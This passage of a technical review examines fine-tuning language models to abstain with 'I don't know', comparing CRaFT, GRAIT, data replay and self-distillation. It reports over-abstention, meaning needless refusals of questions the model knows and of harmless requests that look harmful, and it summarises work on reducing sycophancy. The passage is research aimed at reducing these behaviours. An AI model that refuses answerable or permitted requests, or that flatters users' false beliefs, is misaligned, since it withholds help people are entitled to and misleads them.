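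2. A copy of the model goes through a short "rehearsal" on questions it already answers well. The researchers then measure correctness again.
3. They discard questions that had low correctness but improved during the rehearsal, since a refusal label might soon be wrong for them.
4. From the remaining questions, they keep the most certain of those with high correctness, with their answers, and the least certain of those with low correctness, with "I don't know" as the target.
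5. Supervised fine-tuning starts again from the original model, using the selected examples.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 5,000 training examples from MMLU or 10,000 from TriviaQA. The baselines were the starting model, the same model allowed to decline, fine-tuning on unmodified answers, and a version of R-Tuning that replaces wrong answers with refusals.

To compare the methods, Zhu and colleagues introduced the Truthful Helpfulness Score. If the starting model answers a share $c_0$ correctly and $w_0$ wrongly, and the trained model $c$ and $w$, the score simplifies to

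$$\text{THS}=c-\frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w$$

A model that refuses at random scores zero, because its numbers of right and wrong answers fall by the same proportion. The table shows the results for Llama 3 as percentages. It includes GRAIT, a later method by some of the same researchers, which used the same multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions that none of the methods used for training.

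| Method | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU score | ARC right | ARC wrong | ARC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 80.6 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Allowed to decline | 50.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 65.3 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Unmodified answers | 69.5 | 30.5 | 8.0 | 80.3 | 19.7 | −1.3 |
| R-Tuning version | 63.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 34.0 | 74.1 | 12.7 | 21.4 |
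| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 36.4 | 70.2 | 8.7 | 34.3 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention, yet on MMLU it gave 10.6 percentage points fewer right answers than the R-Tuning version. It still scored higher because it also gave 12 points fewer wrong answers, and on this test the scoring formula weights a wrong answer about twice as heavily as a right one. CRaFT was better at choosing which questions to refuse, but a user who mainly wants correct answers would prefer R-Tuning, the simpler method. Both differences were smaller on Llama 2, where right answers fell from 44.5% to 43.9% and wrong answers from 39.6% to 36.4%.

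These tests link label conflict to over-abstention, but none covers mathematics or code, so they don't show whether it also causes collateral degradation. A link is plausible because a model that can't tell two questions apart by anything it knows can fit opposite labels only by memorizing them, which may take larger changes to the weights. To test this, researchers could hold the questions and the number of refusals fixed, vary only how often similar questions get opposite labels, and measure coding performance. CRaFT's comparisons don't isolate this effect, because its filters also change which questions the model sees.

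In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters using CRaFT and safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on GSM8K and MMLU. Safety training followed by CRaFT substantially reduced general capability, but the reverse order preserved it, so the damage depended on the order of training and not only on the choice of methods.

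### GRAIT

GRAIT applies the gradient formula to individual training examples. It first selects the refusal examples whose gradients best match the average refusal gradient on unknown questions, because those should teach abstention most efficiently. It uses the questions with the highest correctness as answer targets.

It then gives more weight to refusal examples that encourage abstention on unknown questions without encouraging it on known ones. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for saying "I don't know" to question $i$, and let $\bar g_u$ and $\bar g_k$ be the averages of that gradient over unknown and known questions. The weight is

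$$w_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{g_i\cdot(\bar g_u-\bar g_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\tau=0.05$, the value in the experiments, two examples with dot products of 0.02 and 0 would get weights of about 1.2 and 0.8. Computing full gradients for thousands of examples would be expensive, so GRAIT uses the gradients of a LoRA adapter and compresses them with random projections.

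Most of the benefit came from the selection step. On MMLU with Llama 3, removing selection lowered the score from 36.4 to 20.9, while removing the weights lowered it only to 35.5. The weights are meant to limit over-abstention, but they recovered just 0.8 points of right answers. A likely reason, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that training on an example that increases useful abstention usually increases needless abstention too. Across examples, a refusal's influence on unknown questions and its influence on known questions had a correlation of 0.886.

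The derivation of GRAIT's weights also makes two assumptions that conflict when refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse known questions. The first is that the gradients for answering and abstaining are perpendicular, which would mean that learning to refuse leaves the loss on correct answers unchanged. The second is that, on known questions, any gain for the refusal is matched by an equal drop for the answer. The case for GRAIT therefore rests mainly on its results.

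Those results were weaker on open-ended questions outside the training data. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 scored −4.4 with GRAIT and 5.0 when the researchers only told the starting model it could decline. *KARL* notes that GRAIT's labels also stay fixed and are specific to one model. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) softens the all-or-nothing labels by weighting each training example by how consistently the model already answers it correctly.

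Even with better labels, some errors may be hard to distinguish from knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes one class of wrong answers whose internal representations share no consistent pattern, which makes it hard for refusal training to generalize to new cases. The study also found that refusal tuning led the model to refuse wrongly in 29.5% of cases where it had the facts.

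### Refusals as a shortcut

An abstention dataset may repeat the same few words, such as "I don't know", thousands of times. The model can lower its loss on these words by learning when it lacks knowledge, but it can also learn that they tend to follow short questions about obscure names. A rule like this, based on the form of a question, could then affect unrelated tasks that look similar. This could explain why Yang and colleagues' model refused so many MMLU questions once its training data included a few of them, though conflicting labels are another possible cause.

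To separate a shortcut from the other causes, researchers need to keep the questions and labels the same and change only the wording of the refusals. Kim and Kim (2026) did this for safety training in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and rewrote the refusals so that some opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained why, while others contained only the explanation or only the phrase.

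The researchers then tested harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of these requests after training on the phrase and explanation, and with 71% after training on the explanation alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Models trained on the phrase alone complied with 48% of the harmless requests, so brevity was not the main problem. Moving the phrase from the start of the refusal to the end raised compliance with harmless requests from 39% to 60%.

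In this experiment, the shortcut caused needless refusals on similar-looking requests but no clear loss of general capabilities. The average over six benchmarks was 54.1% with the phrase and explanation and 53.3% with the explanation alone. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 47.1% and 47.7%.

No one seems to have run the comparable experiment for "I don't know", but one study shows that abstention can depend on a cue in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on the unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

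Abstention could also spread to other tasks through the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. Son and colleagues built matched sets of questions and found that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety shift a model's internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that, because of such overlap, edits that made models more truthful could also make them easier to trick into answering harmful requests.

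Abstention training may affect unrelated tasks whatever wording the refusals use. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training on 343 replies that implied that the speaker believed itself incapable. This changed the probability that models gave to an "I don't know" option, even though the phrase appeared in only four of the replies. Abstention data might similarly teach a model to treat itself as incapable in general, in which case it should give up more often on hard tasks of every kind.

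### Unfamiliar questions and the default response

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that fine-tuning gives a model a default response for anything it doesn't recognize. When the model has no useful knowledge about a question, it can still reduce its loss by learning which responses usually go with such questions. The best blind guess is the single distribution over responses that minimizes the total loss on the unfamiliar examples $D_{\text{unf}}$:

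$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target for example $i$. The guess does not depend on the question, so if the target for every unfamiliar example is "I don't know", that becomes the default guess.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing the targets of unfamiliar examples. In one MMLU experiment, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over options A to D, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same B and C split.

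One experiment on TriviaQA compared three versions of a model. The version trained on true answers made more errors as questions became less familiar. The version trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. The third version was trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstention rate did not depend on familiarity. The number of "I don't know" targets alone therefore can't explain why the second version abstained more on unfamiliar questions. The random version is also an extreme case of label conflict, since similar questions received opposite targets by chance.

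Reinforcement learning also gave the model a default response to unfamiliar questions. When a right answer scored +2 and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3, the model guessed, since a wrong guess scored no worse than abstaining. When abstaining scored 0 instead, the model abstained. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

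A default of this kind could affect other tasks. A model might decline to write code for an obscure library because the request is as unfamiliar as a hard trivia question. Kang and colleagues did not show this, because they tested only new questions from the same datasets. If this explanation is right, losses should appear as refusals on tasks that were difficult for the starting model, and changing only the target responses for unfamiliar examples should change those losses. Gradient interference differs because it can also produce broken code on familiar tasks that the model still attempts.

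### Training on facts the model does not know

The answer targets in an abstention dataset can do damage as well. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned the PaLM 2-S base model on factual questions and varied the share of answers it did not already know. They sampled 170 answers per question and sorted the questions into four groups:

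| Group | Starting model's answers |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most likely answer is right with every prompt |
| Maybe known | Its most likely answer is right with some prompts |
| Weakly known | Only randomly sampled answers are ever right |
| Unknown | No answer is right |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorized them and was less accurate on other questions. With half of the examples unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

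In a linear fit, test accuracy falls by about 0.8 points when memorized unknown facts make up an additional 10% of the dataset. On question types absent from training, it falls by about 0.3 points. Learning false-seeming facts about where places are can thus make a model worse at recalling who founded a company. As a possible mechanism, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the possibility that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

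Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" removed part of the problem. It made the model more stable over a long run, but reduced the number of correct answers. Accuracy on attempted questions was 61.8% at both the early stop and the end, while the share of questions attempted fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. The model therefore answered about 36% and 34% of all test questions correctly, compared with 43.0% and 38.8% without refusals.

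This suggests that the answerable half of an abstention dataset should leave out answers the model has never produced. R-Tuning's main version, which keeps those answers, may carry the same risk. Training only on the easiest questions can also lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues got 40.5% accuracy when they trained only on highly known facts and 43.6% with maybe-known facts. The gain came mostly from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%.

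GRAIT and CRaFT both favour easy answer targets, and GRAIT's comparison shows a similar drawback. Llama 3 answered 50.4% of MMLU questions correctly and 6.9% wrongly after training on the easiest known questions, compared with 61.4% and 20.5% after training on randomly chosen known questions. Easy targets make the boundary between answering and abstaining clearer, but the model abstains on more questions it only partly knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a comparable trade-off from aligning fine-tuning data with a model's knowledge. The variant that abstained on the most unanswerable questions also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

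Harm from training on unknown facts is recognizable because it grows with the number of passes through the data and largely disappears when researchers filter out the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues observed both effects, but with one model and only on factual questions. They deliberately left out other kinds of tasks, so whether memorizing unknown facts also weakens mathematics or coding remains an open question.

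## Mixing in ordinary instruction data and replaying earlier data

Training on abstention data alone doesn't penalize a model for getting worse at coding or mathematics. The simplest remedy is to mix in ordinary examples, such as coding requests with good replies. An update that makes the model worse at coding then raises the training loss, so training discourages such updates.

Replay mixes in data that comes from earlier stages of the model's training or imitates it. According to *MSSR* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning on a series of tasks, replay is popular partly because it changes only the data. Methods that hold important weights in place must first estimate how much each of billions of weights matters.

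Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning that had nothing to do with honesty. The main exception is a 2023 experiment on sycophancy.

### The mixed loss

Let $\mathcal{L}_a$ be the abstention loss and $\mathcal{L}_g$ the loss on the added general data. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_a+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the general data counts. By the gradient formula from the previous section, one step changes the general loss by about

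$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_g\approx-\eta\left(g_a\cdot g_g+\lambda\,\lVert g_g\rVert^2\right)$$

In the two-weight example, the abstention gradient was $(1,\ 0.5)$ and the general gradient $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.2 and the general gradient has length 1, so the interference vanishes at $\lambda=0.2$. The combined gradient at that weight is the same as the projected gradient, so the abstention loss falls almost as fast as it would without the general data. A larger weight lowers the general loss instead of only keeping it from rising. At $\lambda=1$, each step of size 0.1 lowers the general loss by 0.08 and the abstention loss by 0.105, compared with 0.125 without the general data.

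Developers usually set the weight indirectly, by choosing the proportions of the mixture. If a share $p$ of the examples is general and every example counts equally, then $\lambda=p/(1-p)$. A weight of 0.2 corresponds to one general example for every five abstention examples.

Response length can change the effective mixing ratio. Many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a long reply counts for more than a short one. Suppose a refusal takes 4 tokens and a coding reply takes 200. Five refusals and one coding reply then contribute 20 and 200 tokens, so the general data has 10 times the weight of the refusal data, instead of 0.2 times. Two studies that both report a 5:1 mixture may therefore have trained on very different losses.

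A real model also needs much more varied data than the example suggests, because general capability covers many tasks with different gradients. Suppose the example had a third weight, and translation depended only on that weight. If the gradients for this weight are 0.4 for abstention, 0 for coding and −1 for translation, each step of abstention training raises the translation loss by 0.04. Adding more coding data cannot prevent this, because it does not change the third weight.

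A model can also memorize a small general dataset. Once a model with billions of weights has memorized a few hundred coding examples, their loss and gradient are close to zero, so training on them does almost nothing to stop the model from getting worse at other coding problems.

The gradients also change during training, so no single value of $\lambda$ cancels the interference throughout. A finished model starts near a low point of its general loss, where the general gradient is small. As abstention training moves the weights away from that point, the gradient grows, and training on general data pulls the weights back more strongly. This pull can counter some of the harm from curvature, which projection leaves in place.

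### Where the general data comes from

New instruction examples are the easiest to get. Public datasets such as Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with model-written replies, cover many kinds of request, and a developer can write more examples for any task that seems at risk. Training on these examples protects the skills they exercise, but if their replies are worse than the starting model's, it also moves the model towards that lower quality.

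The original instruction data has less of this problem because the starting model learned its behaviour from it. Replaying it protects instruction following and the tasks that post-training covered. However, many developers publish a model's weights but not this data, as with Llama 2 chat, the starting model in many abstention studies.

Replaying pretraining text preserves broad knowledge and fluency. The text consists of documents rather than requests and replies, so it does little to directly preserve a chat model's conversational behavior. Developers often keep their pretraining data private, but public web text can substitute for it.

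Generating responses from the starting model requires only its weights and a supply of prompts. Training on these responses can preserve any of the model's current behaviour, including behaviour learned through reinforcement learning that no dataset records. This method is unavailable when the developer no longer has the starting model or can access it only through a service that forbids training on its output.

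In abstention training, generated responses can also contradict the abstention data. If the wrong answer "New York" to the question about Willenborg's birthplace enters the replay data, that data trains the model to guess while the abstention data trains it to decline. A developer can avoid this by using generated responses for coding, writing and mathematics, and keeping factual questions only where the answer is known to be right.

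These sources can also be combined. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with public post-training data. The training mixture includes part of that data, along with conversations and reasoning generated by the unmodified model.

### Sycophancy training mixed with instruction data

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) mixed instruction data into honesty fine-tuning and compared general benchmark scores with a control. They started with four versions of Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned models at the time, ranging from 8 to 540 billion parameters.

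The sycophancy data came from 17 public datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis. A program turned each labelled example into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. It then added an invented user, such as a 69-year-old Stanford professor, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

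The researchers also removed claims that the model could not judge correctly. They deleted the user's opinion from 100,000 examples, asked the model about each claim alone, and dropped the examples it got wrong from that model's training set. They reasoned that without this filter, the training targets would agree or disagree with the user for no reason the model could detect, and it might learn to answer at random. In their test, adding the filter changed the 62-billion-parameter model's behavior from erratic to almost perfect.

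The final mixture contained five parts sycophancy data to one part of the original instruction data. Training ran for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

After training, the models repeated the user's view on questions of opinion, such as politics, between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. A second test of sycophancy used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which the user claimed to believe. Before training, the models mostly agreed with the user. Afterward, the three larger models rejected the sums almost every time, but the smallest agreed with all of them. Wei and colleagues suspect that the smallest model was too weak to judge the training claims, so the filter kept only claims that the model had guessed correctly by chance.

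The general tests were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, when the model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

| Starting model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | −0.8 | +3.1 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| 62B | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
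| 62B, longer pretraining | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 540B | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

The sixteen changes average almost exactly zero. The MMLU scores come from a validation set of about 1,500 questions, so even the largest fall is within one standard error of an unpaired comparison. However, all four direct MMLU scores fell, by an average of 0.9 points, so a small real loss is possible.

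For the control, Wei and colleagues continued ordinary instruction tuning for the same 1,000 steps. This changed direct scores by between −3.6 and +0.7 points and lowered one score with reasoning by 4.7 points. The sycophancy mixture was therefore no more harmful than further training on instruction data alone. Instruction data can itself harm a finished model, so mixing it in carries some risk.

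Wei and colleagues added instruction data to prevent forgetting, and they varied its share from nothing to the whole mixture. But they scored these versions only on the two sycophancy tests, so the ablation doesn't show how the share affects forgetting. They also left out the largest model to save compute. On the false sums, a mixture with 16% sycophancy data was enough to change the larger models' behaviour. Higher shares made little further difference until the mixture contained no instruction data, when performance fell. On questions of opinion, more sycophancy data almost always helped, and the largest gains came between 66% and 100%. The 5:1 ratio, or 83% sycophancy data, was a compromise between these two results.

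The experiment shows that a mixture with one-sixth instruction data can reduce sycophancy with little or no loss on two benchmarks. It does not show that the instruction data prevented a loss, because no one has published an MMLU score for a model trained on the sycophancy data alone. The scores may also have dropped little or not at all because the training run was short.

The result from abstention training is less encouraging. In the reinforcement learning experiment by Shi and colleagues, nine-tenths of the training problems were ordinary mathematics, the same subject as the rest, but the model still lost some performance on answerable problems.

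### Replaying pretraining text

OpenAI used pretraining replay in 2022 to repair InstructGPT's lower scores on public language tests, compared with GPT-3, the model it was built from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes adding a pretraining term to the objective, which training maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

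The reward $r$ estimates how much people will like response $y$ to prompt $x$. The term with $\beta$ is a KL penalty that keeps the model $\pi$ close to its supervised fine-tuned version. The last term is the negative of the usual next-token loss on pretraining text, so $\gamma$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in the mixed loss.

The pretraining term reduced the performance drops on every dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Increasing $\beta$ was a simpler remedy, but it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the DROP and SQuADv2 scores. A suitable $\gamma$ restored both with little loss of reward. Human raters liked the models about as much with the pretraining term as without it.

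This was broad preference training, in which honesty was one aim among several. The InstructGPT models were generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version with pretraining replay was slightly less truthful than GPT-3. One small model is weak evidence, but web text contains confident falsehoods, and replaying it could restore some of the behavior that honesty training removes.

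BramVanroy recalls in a Hugging Face post that OpenAI also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, and knows of no public experiment that tested this choice.

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of much smaller amounts. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. Each further training run used one of twelve kinds of text, such as emails, code or legal documents, with pretraining text making up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. They stopped each run where the loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pretraining text.

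Across 1,500 runs, the following formula predicted the pretraining loss with an average error of about 0.5%:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^0+\frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. Replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger would.

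It follows that replay divides the middle term by $(1+Bp)^\alpha$, whatever the size of the model or dataset. The published constants give these divisors:

| New text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 5.6 | 28 | 93 |
| GitHub code | 1.8 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Wikipedia | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

Replay helps most when the new text is unlike the pretraining text. When the smallest model is trained on 30 million tokens of code, the formula predicts that pretraining loss rises by about 0.6 without replay, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by almost half. With 1% replay, the rise is about 0.15. For the largest model, the predicted rise is 0.12 without replay and 0.06 with 1% replay. Most of that 0.06 is the constant $E$, which replay does not remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, because restarting training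 at a higher rate undoes some of the effect of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining.

A 1% share corresponds to a weight of about 0.01, far below the 0.2 in the two-weight example. The spring effect may explain part of the difference, because replay only needs to resist drift over the whole run, not cancel the conflict at every step. Replay at this level hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a result by Kotha and Liang in which replay even improved the target task, with up to 2.06 times the data efficiency.

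Replaying 1% pretraining data works only if the replayed text is varied enough. In one run, 1% amounted to about 600,000 tokens. When the researchers limited the text available for replay, long runs repeated the same passages many times, the model memorized them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose. Short runs needed very little text. An abstention dataset of 8,000 questions at 50 tokens each would hold 400,000 tokens, near the bottom of the range they studied, so finding enough replay text should rarely be a problem.

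There is less reason to expect that mixing in 1% pretraining text would protect a chat model during abstention training. Bethune and colleagues trained small base models to continue documents and measured only loss. A model can keep a low loss on web pages while it becomes worse at following formatting instructions, because it learned that skill later and from other data.

### Replaying old tasks

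Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, replayed instruction data and measured task performance. They started with two sizes of T0, which had learned from instructions built on 50 datasets, and taught each model eight new tasks in turn, including simplifying text, writing haiku and answering questions about COVID-19. The training had no honesty component.

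In a first experiment, T0 was trained on single new tasks while replaying 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the data from each old dataset. It was then tested on 12 other datasets that it could originally handle without having trained on them. The model lost this ability with no replay, but its performance was almost stable with 0.25% and did not change noticeably with 1%. The amount of replay did not affect how well the model learned the new task.

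After training on the full sequence of eight tasks with 1% replay, the 11-billion-parameter model's average fell from 54.2 to 53.7 on the 50 old datasets and from 65.6 to 64.4 on the 12 untrained ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.8 to 47.9 on the old datasets and from 48.2 to 46.6 on the untrained ones. An alternative method, in which the model generates imitations of its old training data, left the smaller model's averages at 32.6 and 33.6, respectively.

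The results on the 12 untrained datasets matter more for abstention training, because no developer can replay every task that users might bring. They show that varied replay can protect skills that the replayed data does not cover. However, the protected skills were fairly close to the replayed ones. They were language skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or working out what a pronoun refers to, and did not include mathematics or programming.

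"1% replay" is also more data than it sounds. Scialom and colleagues counted 100,000 examples for each old dataset, so replaying 1% of all 50 meant 50,000 examples. A new task had at most 100,000. By that count, replayed data made up at least a third of the first mixture, more than the sixth that Wei and colleagues used. Bethune and colleagues' 1%, by contrast, is a share of the mixture itself.

### Replay that the model writes itself

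Without the old data, a developer can have the model produce a substitute. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, do this in four steps:

1. They show the base model two examples of an old task, and it writes a new example in the same style. They use the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken the ability to imitate examples in a prompt.
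2. The latest version of the model, whose abilities they want to keep, answers the new question. Its answer replaces the base model's.
3. A program groups the examples by similarity and keeps those nearest the centre of each group, so that the selection is varied and typical.
4. Fine-tuning runs on the new task's data together with the selected examples.

The main experiment taught Llama 2 7B five tasks in a row, with 2,000 examples each. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a response reproduces. Averaged over three task orders, the final score was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 with replay of 10% of the real old data, and 52.2 with the same amount of data the model wrote itself. Training on all five tasks at once, which leaves no old task to forget, scored 53.1.

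Replaying synthetic data worked better than replaying real data, and the advantage seems to come from the answers. When Huang and colleagues kept the real questions and had the latest model rewrite only the answers, that data also worked better than the real data. The model already assigns high probability to its own wording, so replaying it changes the weights less than replaying text by someone else. The careful selection in step 3 mattered less, and random selection sometimes did better.

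Another experiment came closer to measuring general capabilities. The researchers again taught the five tasks, this time starting from Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. The table shows the model's accuracy on MMLU and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its replies to general requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | AlpacaEval | MMLU | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
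| Starting model | 21.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 |
| No replay | 8.8 | 34.1 | 17.2 |
| 1% of the real old data | 19.5 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| 10% of the real old data | 20.1 | 36.4 | 50.5 |
| Self-written data | 19.7 | 37.1 | 52.1 |

Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves the model's general ability is fair for AlpacaEval, where replay recovered almost nine-tenths of the loss. On MMLU, replay recovered less than half of the loss, and the model remained 3.9 points below its starting score. Ten times as much real data did not help either. Replaying data that imitates Alpaca's instructions seems to have protected how the model answers better than the knowledge it uses to answer, which came from pretraining.

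A short calculation shows what self-written replay does to the loss. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. If the starting model samples the responses at random from its own probabilities, the expected replay loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=H(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

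The first term on the right is the entropy of the starting model, which is fixed. The second measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two agree. The loss is therefore at its minimum when training begins, and its average gradient is zero. In the two-weight example, self-written coding data would not change the first step. It counteracts drift only after drift has begun. It also does not train the model to code better than it did at the start, whereas good coding examples from elsewhere might.

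*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) makes the same connection and tests it on a model with two million parameters, which learned to add, reverse and sort three-digit numbers and to do modular addition, one task after another. Replaying data that the model had generated itself eliminated the forgetting. Matching the starting model's full output probabilities on the replay data worked slightly better than training on the sampled text. A model this small, with four exactly defined tasks, can generate a fair sample of everything it has learned, but replay data generated by a modern chat model will always miss part of its ability.

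Larger models require a method for choosing what data to generate. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes using the model itself to reconstruct a general instruction dataset that resembles the unavailable original, then mixing it with the new data.

### Rewriting the new targets

If training on a model's own wording disturbs the model less, the developer can also have it reword the new task's data. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) do this without adding replay data. They show the starting model each training question with its reference answer and ask it to write its own response. For mathematics, a program checks that the rewritten response reaches the same final answer and restores the original if it does not. They then fine-tune the model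 on the resulting responses.

They tested this on training in tool use, where the model learns to write correct function calls. The table gives scores on that task and two unrelated ones, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming.

| Starting model | Training targets | Tool use | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None (before training) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
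| | Original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None (before training) | 41.1 | 81.6 | 59.8 |
| | Original | 42.9 | 77.8 | 54.3 |
| | Rewritten | 43.8 | 79.5 | 56.1 |

For Llama 2, rewriting removed nearly all of the loss in mathematics. The programming result is less certain, since the gap between 9.8% and 15.2% is only nine problems. For Llama 3, the stronger model, rewriting removed less than half of each loss. Rewriting also did little when Llama 2 was trained on programming. The tool-use score fell from 19.6 to 3.6 with the original targets and to 8.0 with rewritten ones.

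When Yang, Pang and colleagues replaced only some of the original targets, replacing a larger share improved general performance and changed the weights less. This supports their explanation that forgetting happens because the training text differs from the model's own way of writing.

These experiments taught skills rather than abstention, but the method is easy to apply to abstention too. An abstention dataset with thousands of identical "I don't know" targets reads very differently from a chat model's normal writing. Developers could instead give the starting model the question about Willenborg, with the refusal as the reference answer, and ask it to respond in its own words. It might write that it has no reliable information about where Willenborg was born. The varied wording could also weaken the shortcut from stock phrases to refusal. A program would need to confirm that each rewritten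 response still abstains, because the model may well answer "New York" instead.

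## The ratio of answerable to unanswerable examples

The ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions in the abstention data mainly affects how readily the model abstains. The share of abstention data in the whole training mixture, covered in the previous section, mainly affects how well the model keeps its other skills. For example, in a mixture of 1,000 unanswerable questions, 1,000 answerable questions and 8,000 ordinary instructions, the ratio is 1:1 and the share is one fifth.

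The two ratios are easy to confuse because both change the total share of refusals. A model can easily tell a trivia question from a coding request, so it can learn from this mixture that half of all trivia questions call for a refusal, even though an overall figure of "10% unanswerable" sounds cautious.

### How the proportions change the odds of abstaining

Let $U$ mean that a question $x$ is unanswerable and $A$ that it is answerable. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the question is unanswerable:

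$$\frac{P(U\mid x)}{P(A\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid U)}{P(x\mid A)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(A)}$$

The middle fraction is the evidence in the question itself, such as an unfamiliar name. The last fraction depends only on how common unanswerable questions are. If training and use differ only in that respect, the evidence is the same in both, and a model that has learned the training proportions multiplies the true odds by

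$$k=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}$$

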